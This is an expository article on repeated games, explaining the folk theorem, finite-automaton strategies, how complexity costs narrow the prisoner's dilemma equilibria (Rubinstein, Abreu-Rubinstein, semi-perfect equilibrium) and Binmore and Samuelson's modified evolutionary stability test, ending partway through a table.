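# Strategy complexity costs and the choice among equilibria in repeated games

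## Repeated games, the folk theorem and strategies as machines

In a repeated game, the same players play one game again and again, and each sees what the others did in earlier rounds. Economists and biologists use repeated games to study cooperation between parties who have no contract or court to enforce their promises, since the prospect of later retaliation can restrain a player now. These games can have many equilibria (choices of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), ranging from constant cooperation to constant defection. Since the 1980s some game theorists have tried to reduce the number by assuming that complicated strategies are costly to carry out, so that players drop any complication that earns them nothing. This mild-sounding assumption has large effects, though theorists disagree about what they are.

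### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player always gets exactly one more by defecting, 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two sensible players who meet once therefore both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both cooperated.

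The two players still defect if they play a fixed and known number of rounds. In the last round there is no future to protect, so both defect. The second-to-last round is then effectively the last, so both defect there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Cooperation needs a game with no known final round. The infinitely repeated game is best read as a model of players who at every point expect at least one more round.

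An infinite stream of payoffs can be reduced to a single value in two ways. Discounting multiplies each successive round's payoff by a further factor δ between 0 and 1, so that later rounds count for less. The limit of means takes the long-run average payoff per round, so any finite number of early rounds has no effect. Much of the work on complexity uses the limit of means, and the payoffs below are long-run averages except where a discount factor appears.

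The grim strategy cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects forever. Against grim, a player who always cooperates averages 3, while a player who defects gets 4 once and then at best 1 in every later round. With discount factor δ, defecting at once gives an average of at most 4(1 − δ) + δ, or 4 − 3δ, which exceeds 3 only if δ is below one third. A more patient player does best to cooperate, so two such players using grim are in equilibrium.

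### What the folk theorem allows

Grim can enforce much more than steady cooperation. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others can hold that player to are equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give the classical proof in a few lines. The players follow a schedule of moves that gives them the desired payoffs on average. If one player deviates, the others switch permanently to the moves that hurt that player most, so a patient player loses more from the punishment than they gain by deviating.

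In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst one player can do to another is to defect every time, and the victim can still secure 1 by defecting too. The feasible average payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners at (3, 3), (4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4). Removing the points that give either player less than 1 leaves a smaller region with corners at (1, 1), (3⅔, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3⅔), which has two thirds of the original area. Players who are patient enough can achieve any payoff pair in the interior of this smaller region in equilibrium, at least approximately, to any desired precision.

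Some of these equilibria look odd. In one, the players alternate between a round in which both cooperate and a round in which player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Player 1 averages 3.5 and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 accepts being exploited every other round because deviating from the schedule would lead to mutual defection and an average of 1.

Requiring threats to be credible does not shrink the region of payoffs described above. In some games, punishing a deviator also hurts the punisher, who would then rather not go through with it. Game theorists rule out such empty threats by requiring that the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history (subgame perfection). Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the folk theorem still holds under this requirement in two-player games. For the prisoner's dilemma, an older argument, which they credit to Friedman, is enough. Mutual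 defection is already an equilibrium of the one-round game, so once both players are defecting, neither has a reason to stop, and the threat is credible. A sharper prediction therefore has to come from some other restriction on the equilibria.

### Strategies as machines

A strategy prescribes a move after every possible history, so the number of possible strategies is enormous. Neyman says in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing down the number of strategies a player has in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Most of these strategies have no short description. The ones people discuss, like grim, are rare exceptions, and a theory of simplicity needs some way to express how they differ from the rest.

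The device that caught on, following a suggestion by Robert Aumann, is the finite automaton, or machine. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines one as a list of four things, (Q, q⁰, λ, μ):

- Q is a finite set of internal states.
- q⁰ is the state in which the machine starts.
- λ assigns an action, C or D, to each state.
- μ gives the next state, as a function of the current state and the opponent's latest move.

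In each round the machine plays the action attached to its current state, reads the opponent's move and goes to the next state. Its current state is its only memory of past rounds.

Five strategies recur in this literature, and each has a very small machine. In the table, c is a state that plays C and d is a state that plays D.

| Strategy | States | Start | From c, after opponent's C / D | From d, after opponent's C / D |
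|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC (always cooperates) | 1 | c | c / c | – |
| ALLD (always defects) | 1 | d | – | d / d |
| Tit-for-tat (copies the last move) | 2 | c | c / d | c / d |
| Grim | 2 | c | c / d | d / d |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (changes its action after the opponent defects) | 2 | c | c / d | d / c |

The two-state machines behave identically until someone defects. They differ only in when they leave the punishing state. Tit-for-tat leaves when the opponent cooperates, win-stay lose-shift leaves when the opponent defects, and grim never leaves. More elaborate punishments take more states. A machine that answers a defection with exactly three rounds of D and then returns to cooperation needs four states, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment.

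Two machines playing each other produce a definite sequence of play. For example, win-stay, lose-shift against ALLD alternates between c and d forever. It earns 0 and 1 in turn, an average of 0.5, while ALLD earns 4 and 1, an average of 2.5. Every match between two machines eventually enters a loop like this. If the machines have m and n states, there are only m × n possible pairs of states, so some pair must recur, and from then on play repeats. The long-run average payoff therefore always exists.

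Restricting players to finite machines rules out some strategies, such as playing C, then D, then C and two D's, then C and three D's, and so on, because the number of D's grows without limit. But as Rubinstein points out, the restriction leaves the folk theorem almost unchanged. A machine can run any repeating schedule with one state per step, plus one more state for permanent punishment. The lopsided equilibrium with payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5 needs only three states per player. Simplicity can therefore narrow the set of equilibria only if players care about it.

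### Why count states

Rubinstein measures complexity by the number of states and calls the measure very naive. It ignores, for example, how intricate the transitions between states are. Kalai and Stanford (1988) nonetheless give a good argument for it in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*. After any history of play, a strategy determines a strategy for the rest of the game, called a continuation. Grim has two continuations, grim itself if no one has defected and ALLD if anyone has. ALLC has only one, because it cooperates whatever happens. Kalai and Stanford define a strategy's complexity as its number of distinct continuations, and they observe that this equals the number of states in the smallest machine that can play the strategy.

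A machine's current state fixes its responses to all future play, so two histories that call for different future behaviour must leave it in different states. The machine therefore needs at least one state for each distinct continuation. One state per continuation is also enough, because the continuation determines both the current action and what follows each reply. The minimum number of states therefore depends only on the strategy, not on which machine implements it. Neyman proves a version restricted to histories that the player's own strategy allows, and Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, treat the equivalence as the foundation for using machine size as a measure of complexity.

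An alternative measure of complexity is the length of recall, meaning how many past rounds a player has to look at. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, argues that the number of states is often a better measure, because people can remember one important fact from long ago even when they cannot process much at once, and because some intuitively simple strategies are infinitely complex when measured by recall. For example, a player using Grim who can consult only the opponent's last ten moves would stop punishing a defection once it was eleven rounds back, whereas a machine can record the defection in a single state.

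### What the player pays for

In the machine game, each player chooses a machine once, at the start, and cares about both their average payoff and the number of states in their machine. The literature models these preferences in two ways.

With a lexicographic complexity cost, a player picks the machine with the higher payoff and considers size only when payoffs are equal. With a positive cost, each state costs a fixed amount c, so a machine with n states that earns π is worth π − cn. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) uses the positive cost. The two forms can rank the same machines differently. If one machine earns 3 with 2 states and another earns 3.01 with 50, a lexicographic player picks the larger machine. A player with a positive cost of c = 0.001 picks the smaller one, because it is worth 2.998 and the larger one is worth 2.96. Rubinstein, who uses the lexicographic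 form, presents it as an approximation to the case where costs are tiny relative to payoffs.

In Rubinstein's account, the player incurs a small maintenance cost in every round for each state in the machine, whether or not play ever reaches that state. He compares this to organisations and human abilities that decay when nobody uses them. Everything that follows depends on this feature, because if only the states in use were costly, a threat that is never carried out would add no cost.

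The complexity cost also covers only running a strategy, not working out which strategy is best. Rubinstein explicitly sets the second kind of cost aside. Ben-Porath draws the same distinction and suggests picturing players of unlimited ability who must act through limited devices, such as computers. Ben-Porath (1990) shows, in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, that finding a best reply is computationally hard when a player is unsure which machine the opponent has chosen, although it becomes tractable if the number of machines the opponent might be using is known in advance. Players in the machine game solve such problems at no cost and then economise on states, which is a slightly strange picture of limited rationality.

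### How grim unravels

When two grim players meet in the machine game, each earns 3 and uses a machine with two states. Neither player ever defects, so neither machine ever enters its punishing state. That state is an unused threat, but keeping it still adds to the player's complexity cost.

Player 1 can delete the punishment state, leaving a one-state machine that always plays C (ALLC). ALLC also earns 3 against grim, so player 1 saves a state without lowering the payoff. Player 1 therefore prefers ALLC under a lexicographic cost, because the payoffs tie, and under any positive cost c per state, because 3 − c exceeds 3 − 2c. Player 2 then gains by switching to ALLD, because player 1 no longer punishes defection.

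| Player 1 | Player 2 | Average payoffs | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | Grim | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| ALLC | Grim | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| ALLD | ALLD | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each row differs from the one above by a single change that benefits the player who makes it. The changes stop in the last row because no strategy earns more than 1 against ALLD and no machine has fewer than one state.

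Player 1's punishing state is valuable because it deters player 2. But a test for equilibrium holds player 2's machine fixed while player 1 reconsiders, and since that machine is already cooperating, player 1 gains nothing from deterrence. The same argument rules out an equilibrium between two tit-for-tat players or two win-stay, lose-shift players, because their punishing states also go unused. Van Veelen and García note that, in general, no equilibrium with complexity costs can contain an unused state.

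The table shows that a pair of grim players is not an equilibrium of the machine game. It does not mean that players will end up in mutual defection, and it leaves open which other pairs are equilibria. Theorists have given four answers to that question.

Rubinstein, and then Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, concluded that complexity costs sharply reduce the set of equilibria but do not select a single one. A threat can survive if the states that carry it are also used in ordinary play. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson added an evolutionary test to the same game and found that simplicity and evolution together select efficient cooperation, with both machines cooperating in almost every round. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, replied that the standard evolutionary test, applied to the same preferences, leaves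 ALLD as the only stable strategy. A third view is that small costs rule out very little. David Cooper showed that, with a small positive cost, neutrally stable strategies (those that no rare mutant can outperform) can produce average payoffs close to any value between 1 and 3. Van Veelen and García extended that result to players who discount the future, for whom parts of that range are excluded. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, explore the limits of Abreu and Rubinstein's theorem with a different approach.

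## The view that complexity costs narrow the equilibria but do not choose one

Two grim machines are not in equilibrium, because either player can do better by deleting the punishing state. Abreu and Rubinstein showed more generally that in every equilibrium of the machine game, the two machines have the same number of states, pass through them in step, and change their actions at the same time. These requirements rule out most of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows, but they still permit constant defection, near-constant cooperation, and infinitely many outcomes in between. On this view, complexity costs only narrow the set of equilibria, and something else has to determine which of the remaining ones the players reach.

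The proof assumes only that players prefer a smaller machine at a given payoff and a higher payoff at a given size, so the result covers both lexicographic and positive costs. It is easiest to follow when players discount the future, even slightly, because each move a best reply makes during play must then be optimal at that point. With long-run averages, a single wasted round does not lower a player's payoff, so the argument is longer, but it leads to the same payoffs. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, credits the shorter version of the proof to Michele Piccione.

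### Why the machines are equal in size

Suppose player 1 chooses a machine with m states. When we test for equilibrium, we hold this machine fixed, so player 2 can work out which state it is in after any history. Player 1's later actions depend only on that state and on player 2's moves from then on. Player 2 therefore only needs to pick one best action for each of the m states, whatever history led to it.

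Player 2 can carry out this plan with a machine that has one state for each state of player 1's machine. In each state, it plays the best action against the corresponding state of player 1's machine, then moves to the state that corresponds to the one player 1's machine enters next. It does not have to observe player 1's moves, because its state always corresponds to player 1's. This machine earns the highest payoff that any strategy of any size can earn against player 1's machine, and it needs at most m states.

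In equilibrium, player 2 therefore never uses a machine with more than m states, since the copy would be smaller and earn at least as high a payoff. The same reasoning applies to player 1, so the two machines must have the same number of states. It also follows that each player earns the highest payoff available against the other's machine. Every equilibrium of the machine game is therefore also an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game, so complexity costs in this setting can remove equilibria but not create new ones.

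Biologists have studied the similar question of how many past rounds a player needs to remember. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that a player gains no advantage by remembering more than the opponent does. *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, shows that a player can play optimally against an opponent who looks back n rounds while looking back fewer than n, under two conditions. The opponent's strategy must be reactive, meaning that it depends only on the other player's recent moves, and the game must be additive, meaning that each payoff is the sum of a part set by one's own move and a part set by the other player's. The prisoner's dilemma used here is additive, because a player's own defection adds 1 to their payoff and the other's cooperation adds 3. The result concerns best replies and measures memory by the number of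 rounds recalled, so it does not conflict with the rule that equilibrium machines have equal numbers of states.

### Why the players change actions together

The schedule that pays 3.5 and 1.5, in which player 1 defects every other round and player 2 always cooperates, shows what goes wrong when only one player changes actions. Suppose the players also open with a run of mutual defection long enough to serve as a punishment, so that no state goes unused. Player 2 then has two states in which it cooperates, one for each round of the schedule. It needs two only to keep count, so that it can notice if player 1 defects out of turn.

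Player 2 can merge these states into one that keeps playing C. The sequence of play stays the same, and player 2 still averages 1.5 with one fewer state. But player 2 can no longer tell a scheduled defection from an unscheduled one, so player 1 gains by defecting every time. The schedule is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the players began by using their punishment.

The general argument has the same form. Suppose that player 2 takes the same action in two rounds while player 1 cooperates in one and defects in the other. Player 1's machine must be in different states in those rounds, because each state has only one action. Player 2's copy of that machine has a counterpart for each of these states, but both counterparts can play the same action. Player 2 can therefore replace them with a single state that plays this action. The machine then continues as it would have from one of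 the old states if player 1 cooperated, and as it would have from the other if player 1 defected.

The new machine earns the highest possible payoff with m − 1 states, so player 2 would prefer it to any machine with m states. That contradicts the equality of sizes. Rubinstein describes player 1 as providing a free service, because player 2 need not count rounds when player 1's behaviour already marks them.

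In equilibrium, then, whenever one player repeats an earlier action, the other player repeats the action that went with it. With only two actions each, both players switch in the same round or neither does. So if (C,C) occurs, the only other possible outcome is (D,D), and if (C,D) occurs, the only other possible outcome is (D,C).

### Why no state recurs before the cycle closes

The opening consists of the rounds, if any, before play settles into its repeating cycle. The matching of actions can be used to show that each machine uses every state exactly once before the cycle starts again.

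Let t be the first round in which either machine returns to a state it has already visited, and suppose player 1's machine is back in the state it occupied in round r. Player 1 takes the same action as in round r, so player 2 must also repeat its own action from that round. Player 1's machine therefore has the same state and input as in round r, and it moves to the same next state. The same argument applies in every later round, so player 1's machine repeats the states of rounds r to t − 1 forever. An equilibrium machine has no unused states, so player 1's machine has exactly t − 1 states.

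Player 2's machine has also used all of its t − 1 states by round t, so it too must return to an old one. If it returned to its state from a round later than r, its state from round r would never occur again. Player 2 could then delete that state and go straight to the one occupied in round t, because player 1's machine is in the same state in rounds r and t. If player 2's machine returned to its state from a round earlier than r, player 1 could delete a state in the same way. Both machines must therefore return in round t to their states from round r.

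Rubinstein had earlier proved this for the cycle, with payoffs measured as long-run averages, by comparing stretches of play. If player 1's machine is in the same state at two points in a cycle, player 2 could repeat the stretch between them forever, or skip it every time. Neither option can beat the full cycle, so player 2's average payoff over the stretch must equal the cycle's average. Suppose the shortest stretch after which either machine repeats a state is h rounds long, and the machine that repeats is player 1's. If this stretch is shorter than the whole cycle, player 2's machine occupies h + 1 different states from the start of the stretch to its end, counting both. A machine that counts off the h rounds and starts again would give player 2 the same average payoff with only h states. The argument requires that player 2 can change machines once the cycle has begun. Rubinstein's 1986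 model allows this, and it matters a great deal for cooperation.

### The payoffs that remain

With two actions each, the repeating cycle can mix only (C,C) with (D,D) or (C,D) with (D,C). On the standard table, a cycle that spends a share α of its rounds in (C,C) and the rest in (D,D) gives each player an average of 1 + 2α, so the payoffs lie on the segment from (1,1) to (3,3). A cycle that spends a share α in (D,C) and the rest in (C,D) gives player 1 an average of 4α and player 2 an average of 4 − 4α, so the payoffs lie on the segment from (4,0) to (0,4). Each player can secure 1 by always defecting, so only the part of this second segment between (3,1) and (1,3) can arise in equilibrium.

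The two segments cross at (2,2). The folk theorem's four-sided region has an area of 5⅓, while the cross has no area. Equal payoffs can be anything from 1 to 3, but unequal payoffs must add up to 4, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation. The pair (3.5, 1.5) is not on the cross because its payoffs are unequal and add up to 5.

The equilibrium payoffs fill the segments densely but not completely, because a finite cycle can produce only rational shares. The end points (3,1) and (1,3) are not equilibrium payoffs either, because a player who averages exactly 1 could do at least as well with ALLD, which has a single state.

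Abreu and Rubinstein studied symmetric games with two actions per player, long-run average payoffs and a lexicographic complexity cost. They proved that every equilibrium payoff lies on one of these two diagonals, and that payoffs on the main diagonal are always attainable. They call the effect a striking discontinuity because a cost that only breaks ties removes almost all of the payoff region allowed by the folk theorem. Hernández and Solan point out that the same restriction holds for small positive costs if players do not randomise over machines.

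However, both (1,1) and (3,3) remain after the filter is applied, as does every level of partial cooperation between them. The theory therefore still cannot predict whether two players will cooperate.

### Cooperation after a show of punishment

Mutual cooperation is among the surviving payoffs, so some machine must be able to punish defection without keeping an unused state. Rubinstein's 2018 account gives an example with two states, which he calls Showoff and Cooperative. The machine starts in Showoff, where it plays D, and moves to Cooperative only if the opponent also plays D. In Cooperative it plays C, and returns to Showoff if the opponent plays D. This machine is win-stay, lose-shift with a different starting state.

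When two copies meet, both defect in the first round. Each then switches state because the other defected, and both cooperate in every later round. Each copy's long-run average payoff is 3, and each has used both of its states.

A best reply to a two-state machine needs only one action for each state, so there are just four plans to check.

| Action while the machine is in Showoff / Cooperative | Payoffs by round | Average | States needed |
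|---|---|---|---|
| D / C | 1, 3, 3, 3, … | 3 | 2 |
| D / D (ALLD) | 1, 4, 1, 4, … | 2.5 | 1 |
| C / C (ALLC) | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 1 |
| C / D | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 1 |

The last two plans lead to the same play, because a machine in Showoff stays there as long as the other player cooperates. Only the first plan earns 3, and it requires two states because it uses both actions. Rubinstein puts ALLD's average at 1, but the machine's transitions give 2.5, which is still less than 3. The pair is therefore in equilibrium under a lexicographic cost. With a positive cost c per state, each player's machine earns a net 3 − 2c, against 2.5 − c for ALLD, so the equilibrium holds if c is at most one half.

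With discounting, the opening round slightly lowers the players' average payoff. They earn 1 in the first round and 3 afterwards, for a discounted average of 1 + 2δ, or 2.8 when δ is 0.9. A player who later defects gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next, so the threat deters defection only if δ is at least one half. A longer opening delays cooperation but also lengthens the punishment, which can sustain cooperation among less patient players. With k opening rounds, the condition becomes 2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 1, and the lowest δ that satisfies it approaches grim's threshold of one third as k grows.

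The same device supports partial cooperation. Both players can open with two rounds of D and then alternate between D and C forever, for an average of 2. Each machine has four states and returns to its first state if the opponent defects in a cooperative round. Against this machine, ALLD earns 4 in one round out of four and 1 in the others, an average of 1.75. With only one opening round, ALLD would also average 2 but with a single state, so the arrangement would not be an equilibrium. Hernández and Solan's general construction starts with a long run of mutual defection, followed by the desired cycle, and any deviation sends the machine back to the start. They suggest reading the opening as a signal of strength.

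### Why the show has to come first

A cycle containing some (D,D) rounds still needs an opening, because the defecting states it regularly uses cannot double as punishment. For example, in a cycle of two rounds of (D,D) followed by two rounds of (C,C), each player averages 2. If player 1 defects in the second cooperative round, it earns 4 instead of 3. Player 2's machine can respond only by moving to one of its four states. The schedule already sends it to the first defecting state, which is the worst one for player 1, and any other state would bring the next cooperative round closer. Player 1 therefore gains a point from defecting and loses nothing in later rounds.

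Rubinstein's proof covers every cycle that includes (C,C) and has no opening phase before it. Defecting in a cooperative round earns an extra point and moves the opponent's machine to a different place in the cycle. The only possible penalty is losing the stretch of play that this move skips. To deter the defection, that stretch must have a higher average payoff than the whole cycle.

If the stretch ends with (D,D) rounds, removing them raises its average further and leaves a stretch that ends with a cooperative round. A player must have no reason to defect in that round either, so another better-than-average stretch must follow it, and then another. The cycle is finite, so this chain of stretches eventually returns to a round it has already reached. Between the two visits, the chain goes around the cycle a whole number of times, so its average over that span must equal the cycle's average.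 But every stretch in the chain has a higher average than the cycle, which is a contradiction. At least one cooperative round is therefore unprotected.

A cooperative equilibrium needs punishing states outside the cycle. A player who never entered those states would delete them, so play must pass through them before cooperation begins.

### Letting players drop states during play

In the equilibria with a show of punishment, each player chooses a machine once and keeps it. The Showoff state is never active again after the first round, yet neither player may remove it. Rubinstein's 1986 model, which preceded his work with Abreu, lets players remove states during the game. Because every state adds a complexity cost in every round, players gain by removing a state as soon as it has no further use, whatever purpose it served earlier.

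He therefore proposed a stricter solution, semi-perfect equilibrium. It requires that, in every round the players actually reach, neither can gain by switching to another machine, given the current state of the opponent's machine. A gain is either a higher average payoff or the same payoff with fewer states. The option to switch is part of the solution concept, not a move in the game. If players could change machines in every round as an ordinary move, each would need only one state at a time, and the real complexity would shift to the rule for choosing the next machine.

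The showoff pair fails this test in the second round. By then both machines are in Cooperative and will stay there, so player 1 can switch to ALLC, keep earning 3 and save a state. The switch removes the threat against player 2, as it did with grim. A longer opening does not help, because the players can discard all of it once the cycle begins.

Only states in the cycle remain, and no such cycle can sustain (C,C), so the players must either defect forever or alternate between (D,C) and (C,D). Rubinstein's payoffs are each one point lower than the standard ones, with 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. He found that the players must receive either (0,0) or a point strictly between (2,0) and (0,2). On the standard scale, this is (1,1) or a point strictly between (3,1) and (1,3).

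Alternation works because each player's threat is also part of ordinary play. Rubinstein calls the simplest version "Give and Take". In the Take state, a machine plays D and moves to Give only after the opponent plays C. In Give, it plays C and then moves to Take, whatever the opponent does. One machine starts in Take and the other in Give, so each player alternates between earning 4 and 0, averaging 2 on the standard table.

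If a player refuses to give, the opponent stays in Take and keeps defecting, so the refusing player earns at most 1 per round until the refusal ends. Always cooperating averages 1.5 and always defecting averages 1, so no one-state machine earns 2. Both players keep using both states forever, so neither state ever becomes redundant. The turns can also be unequal. If player 1 takes for two rounds and gives for one, player 1 averages 2⅔ and player 2 averages 1⅓, and each machine needs three states.

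| Repeating play | Average payoffs | Folk theorem | Machines chosen once | States can be dropped during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (D,D) | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (C,C) | 3, 3 | Yes | Yes, after an opening | No |
| (D,D), (C,C) | 2, 2 | Yes | Yes, after an opening | No |
| (D,C), (C,D) | 2, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (D,C), (D,C), (C,D) | 2⅔, 1⅓ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (C,C), (D,C) | 3.5, 1.5 | Yes | No | No |

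Even the stricter test leaves more than one outcome, but it rules out the best one, so the most the players can earn between them falls from 6 to 4. Whether cooperation survives depends on whether a player can drop a capacity it isn't using once the relationship is running smoothly, which the prisoner's dilemma itself does not specify. Fixed machines are a fair model of an inherited instinct or a program that no one will revise, but not of a firm that reviews its costs every year. Rubinstein's story about recurring fees fits such a firm better.

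*Bounded rationality, strategy simplification, and equilibrium* (Chen 2013) makes the opposite change by assuming that a player does not simplify a machine if the simpler version would give the other player a reason to deviate. A grim player would then keep the punishing state, because deleting it would invite defection. But this player must anticipate the opponent's reaction, which an ordinary equilibrium test does not require. This is a reasonable description of someone who understands the purpose of deterrence, but it gives up the assumption that players drop any complication that does not raise their payoff.

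### How the result depends on the stage game

In larger games, there are more ways to pair each of player 1's actions with a different action of player 2's. A cycle can mix outcomes from only one such pairing, and each player must average more than the opponent can hold them to. Hernández and Solan give an example in which each player has three actions, A, B and D. The players earn (1,1) if both choose A or both choose B, (3,2) if one chooses A and the other B, and (0,0) if anyone chooses D. The folk theorem allows a triangle of payoffs with corners at (0,0), (1,1) and (3,2). Matched play allows only the two sides that meet at (0,0), because no pairing includes both a (1,1) outcome and a (3,2) outcome.

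This dependence on the list of actions is a problem for the theory. Piccione's *Finite automata equilibria with discounting* (1992) studies discounted games in which some stage-game actions have duplicates, meaning extra actions with the same payoffs. With duplicates, some of the restrictions no longer rule anything out, and when complexity costs are minimal, the full folk theorem holds again.

The lopsided schedule shows how this can happen. Suppose player 2 has two ways of cooperating, C and C′, which differ only in that player 1 can tell them apart. Player 2 plays C when player 1 cooperates and C′ when player 1 defects. Both players now change actions in every round, so the play satisfies the matching rule while still averaging 3.5 and 1.5. If player 2 merges the two cooperating states, player 1's machine can detect the wrong kind of cooperation and punish it, so player 2 still has to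 keep count.

If both players have two versions of each action, one matched cycle can include all four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma. Player 1 plays C when player 2 plays C, C′ when player 2 plays D, D when player 2 plays C′, and D′ when player 2 plays D′. Such cycles can mix the four outcomes in any proportion, which covers the whole folk region.

People usually have several ways to do the same thing. A supplier can deliver in the morning or the afternoon, and a colleague can agree by email or in person. If such differences are visible and cost nothing, players can use them to keep track of where they are in a schedule, and the set of equilibrium payoffs expands from the cross back to the full region. The strong restriction therefore applies to a game with just two actions and no such variants, and it is hard to say which real interactions that game describes well.

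The order of moves matters just as much, but in the opposite direction. In *Finite automata play a repeated extensive game*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1993) proved that if players in the stage game move in turn and see every earlier move, any equilibrium of the machine game repeats the same stage-game equilibrium in every round. In a prisoner's dilemma where player 2 moves after seeing player 1's choice, this means both players defect in every round.

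Player 2 no longer needs memory to respond, because a single state can now hold a plan for the whole round, such as "cooperate after cooperation, defect after defection". In equilibrium, player 2's replies must match player 1's moves, so one state with a suitable plan can produce all of them. Player 2 therefore uses a one-state machine, and so does player 1, because the machines are equal in size. Neither player can then react to earlier rounds, so each chooses the best reply to a fixed plan. If player 2's plan rewards cooperation, player 2 gains by switching to a plan that always defects, and player 1 then defects as well. The argument assumes that a conditional plan is no more complex than an unconditional one. Cooperation can return if responding to moves within the round also counts as complexity.

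## The view that simplicity and evolution together select efficient cooperation

The players in Rubinstein's 1986 model cannot sustain mutual cooperation because they discard a state as soon as it has no further use. Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in repeated games played by finite automata*, keep each machine fixed for the whole game and let evolution select the machines, so no player reasons about the opponent's machine. Machines that earn more displace those that earn less, and smaller machines are favored only among those that earn the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the machines that survive cooperate with each other in almost every round. On this view, evolution selects the best of Abreu and Rubinstein's equilibria.

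Papers in this tradition often describe "metaplayers" who pick machines to play for them. Torstensson (2005), in *Evolutionary Stability in Bargaining with an Asymmetric Breakdown Point*, treats the metaplayers as a metaphor for selection and explains why selection would favour small machines. People learn strategies from each other and are more likely to make mistakes when copying a strategy with more states. Most copying errors produce a strategy that plays badly, and its user soon looks for another. Simple strategies therefore spread more reliably than complicated ones that earn the same.

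Copying errors don't quite justify the assumption that simplicity only breaks ties between machines that earn the same. They would hold back a large machine even if it earned slightly more than a small one, so they resemble a small positive cost of complexity more than a tie-breaking rule.

### Why look-alikes defeat the usual test

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants cannot invade a population that uses it. Let a be the residents' machine and b the mutants' machine, and let P(a, b) be the long-run average that a earns against b. With payoffs alone, a is an ESS if every possible b satisfies one of two conditions:

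- P(a, a) > P(b, a), so mutants do worse than residents against residents.
- P(a, a) = P(b, a) and P(a, b) > P(b, b), so mutants do equally well against residents but worse against mutants.

Mutants are rare, so almost every opponent is a resident, and in most one-round games the first condition is enough to determine whether a mutant can invade. In a repeated game, however, two machines can respond differently to a defection and still play identically if no one defects. For example, ALLC can enter a population of grim machines, and both players still get 3 in every match. Selection then favors neither machine, so the share of ALLC can drift up or down by chance.

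The drift matters because ALLC does not punish defectors. If a share s of the population uses ALLC and the rest use grim, an ALLD mutant earns an average of 4s + (1 − s) = 1 + 3s. Once s passes two thirds, this exceeds 3 and defection spreads. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, credits Boyd and Lorberbaum, and separately Farrell and Ware, with the general finding that such look-alikes prevent any strategy from being an ESS when only payoffs count.

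Penalising extra states does not solve the problem, because it breaks the tie between ALLC and grim in favour of ALLC and leaves ties between machines of the same size. For example, the two-state machine described earlier, which Binmore and Samuelson call Tat-for-Tit, opens with D and cooperates once the opponent has defected too. Changing one transition, so that the machine stays in its cooperative state whatever the opponent does, gives a machine with the same number of states that plays identically against Tat-for-Tit and against itself. Binmore and Samuelson call this machine toothless, because it can never punish a defection once it has begun to cooperate.

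### The modified test

Binmore and Samuelson responded with the modified evolutionarily stable strategy, or MESS. A machine a is a MESS if every other machine b satisfies at least one of these conditions:

1. P(a, a) > P(b, a). Mutants earn less than residents against residents.
2. P(a, a) = P(b, a) and P(a, b) > P(b, b). Mutants match residents against residents but earn less against mutants.
3. Both comparisons end in a tie, so that P(b, a) = P(a, a) and P(b, b) = P(a, b), and the mutant has at least as many states as the resident.

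The first two conditions are the ordinary ESS conditions applied to payoffs alone. Size enters only in the third, when the two machines earn the same against every mixture of residents and mutants. The third condition also allows machines of equal size to coexist, since otherwise, as Volij notes, no machine would meet all three conditions. He objects to the order of the comparisons, because under the standard ESS test size would count before how mutants fare against each other.

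Here is how the test applies to some familiar machines, with a as the resident and b as the mutant.

| Resident a | Mutant b | P(a, a) | P(b, a) | P(a, b) | P(b, b) | States a, b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | ALLC | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2, 1 | Mutant enters because it is smaller |
| Tat-for-Tit | ALLC | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2, 1 | Condition 1 keeps it out |
| Tat-for-Tit | ALLD | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2, 1 | Condition 1 keeps it out |
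| Tat-for-Tit | Toothless version | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2, 2 | Condition 3 holds, so both can coexist |
| ALLD | Grim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 2 | Mutant enters because it earns more with its own kind |

Tit-for-tat fails because it never uses its punishing state in a cooperative population, whereas Tat-for-Tit needs its defecting state for the first round.

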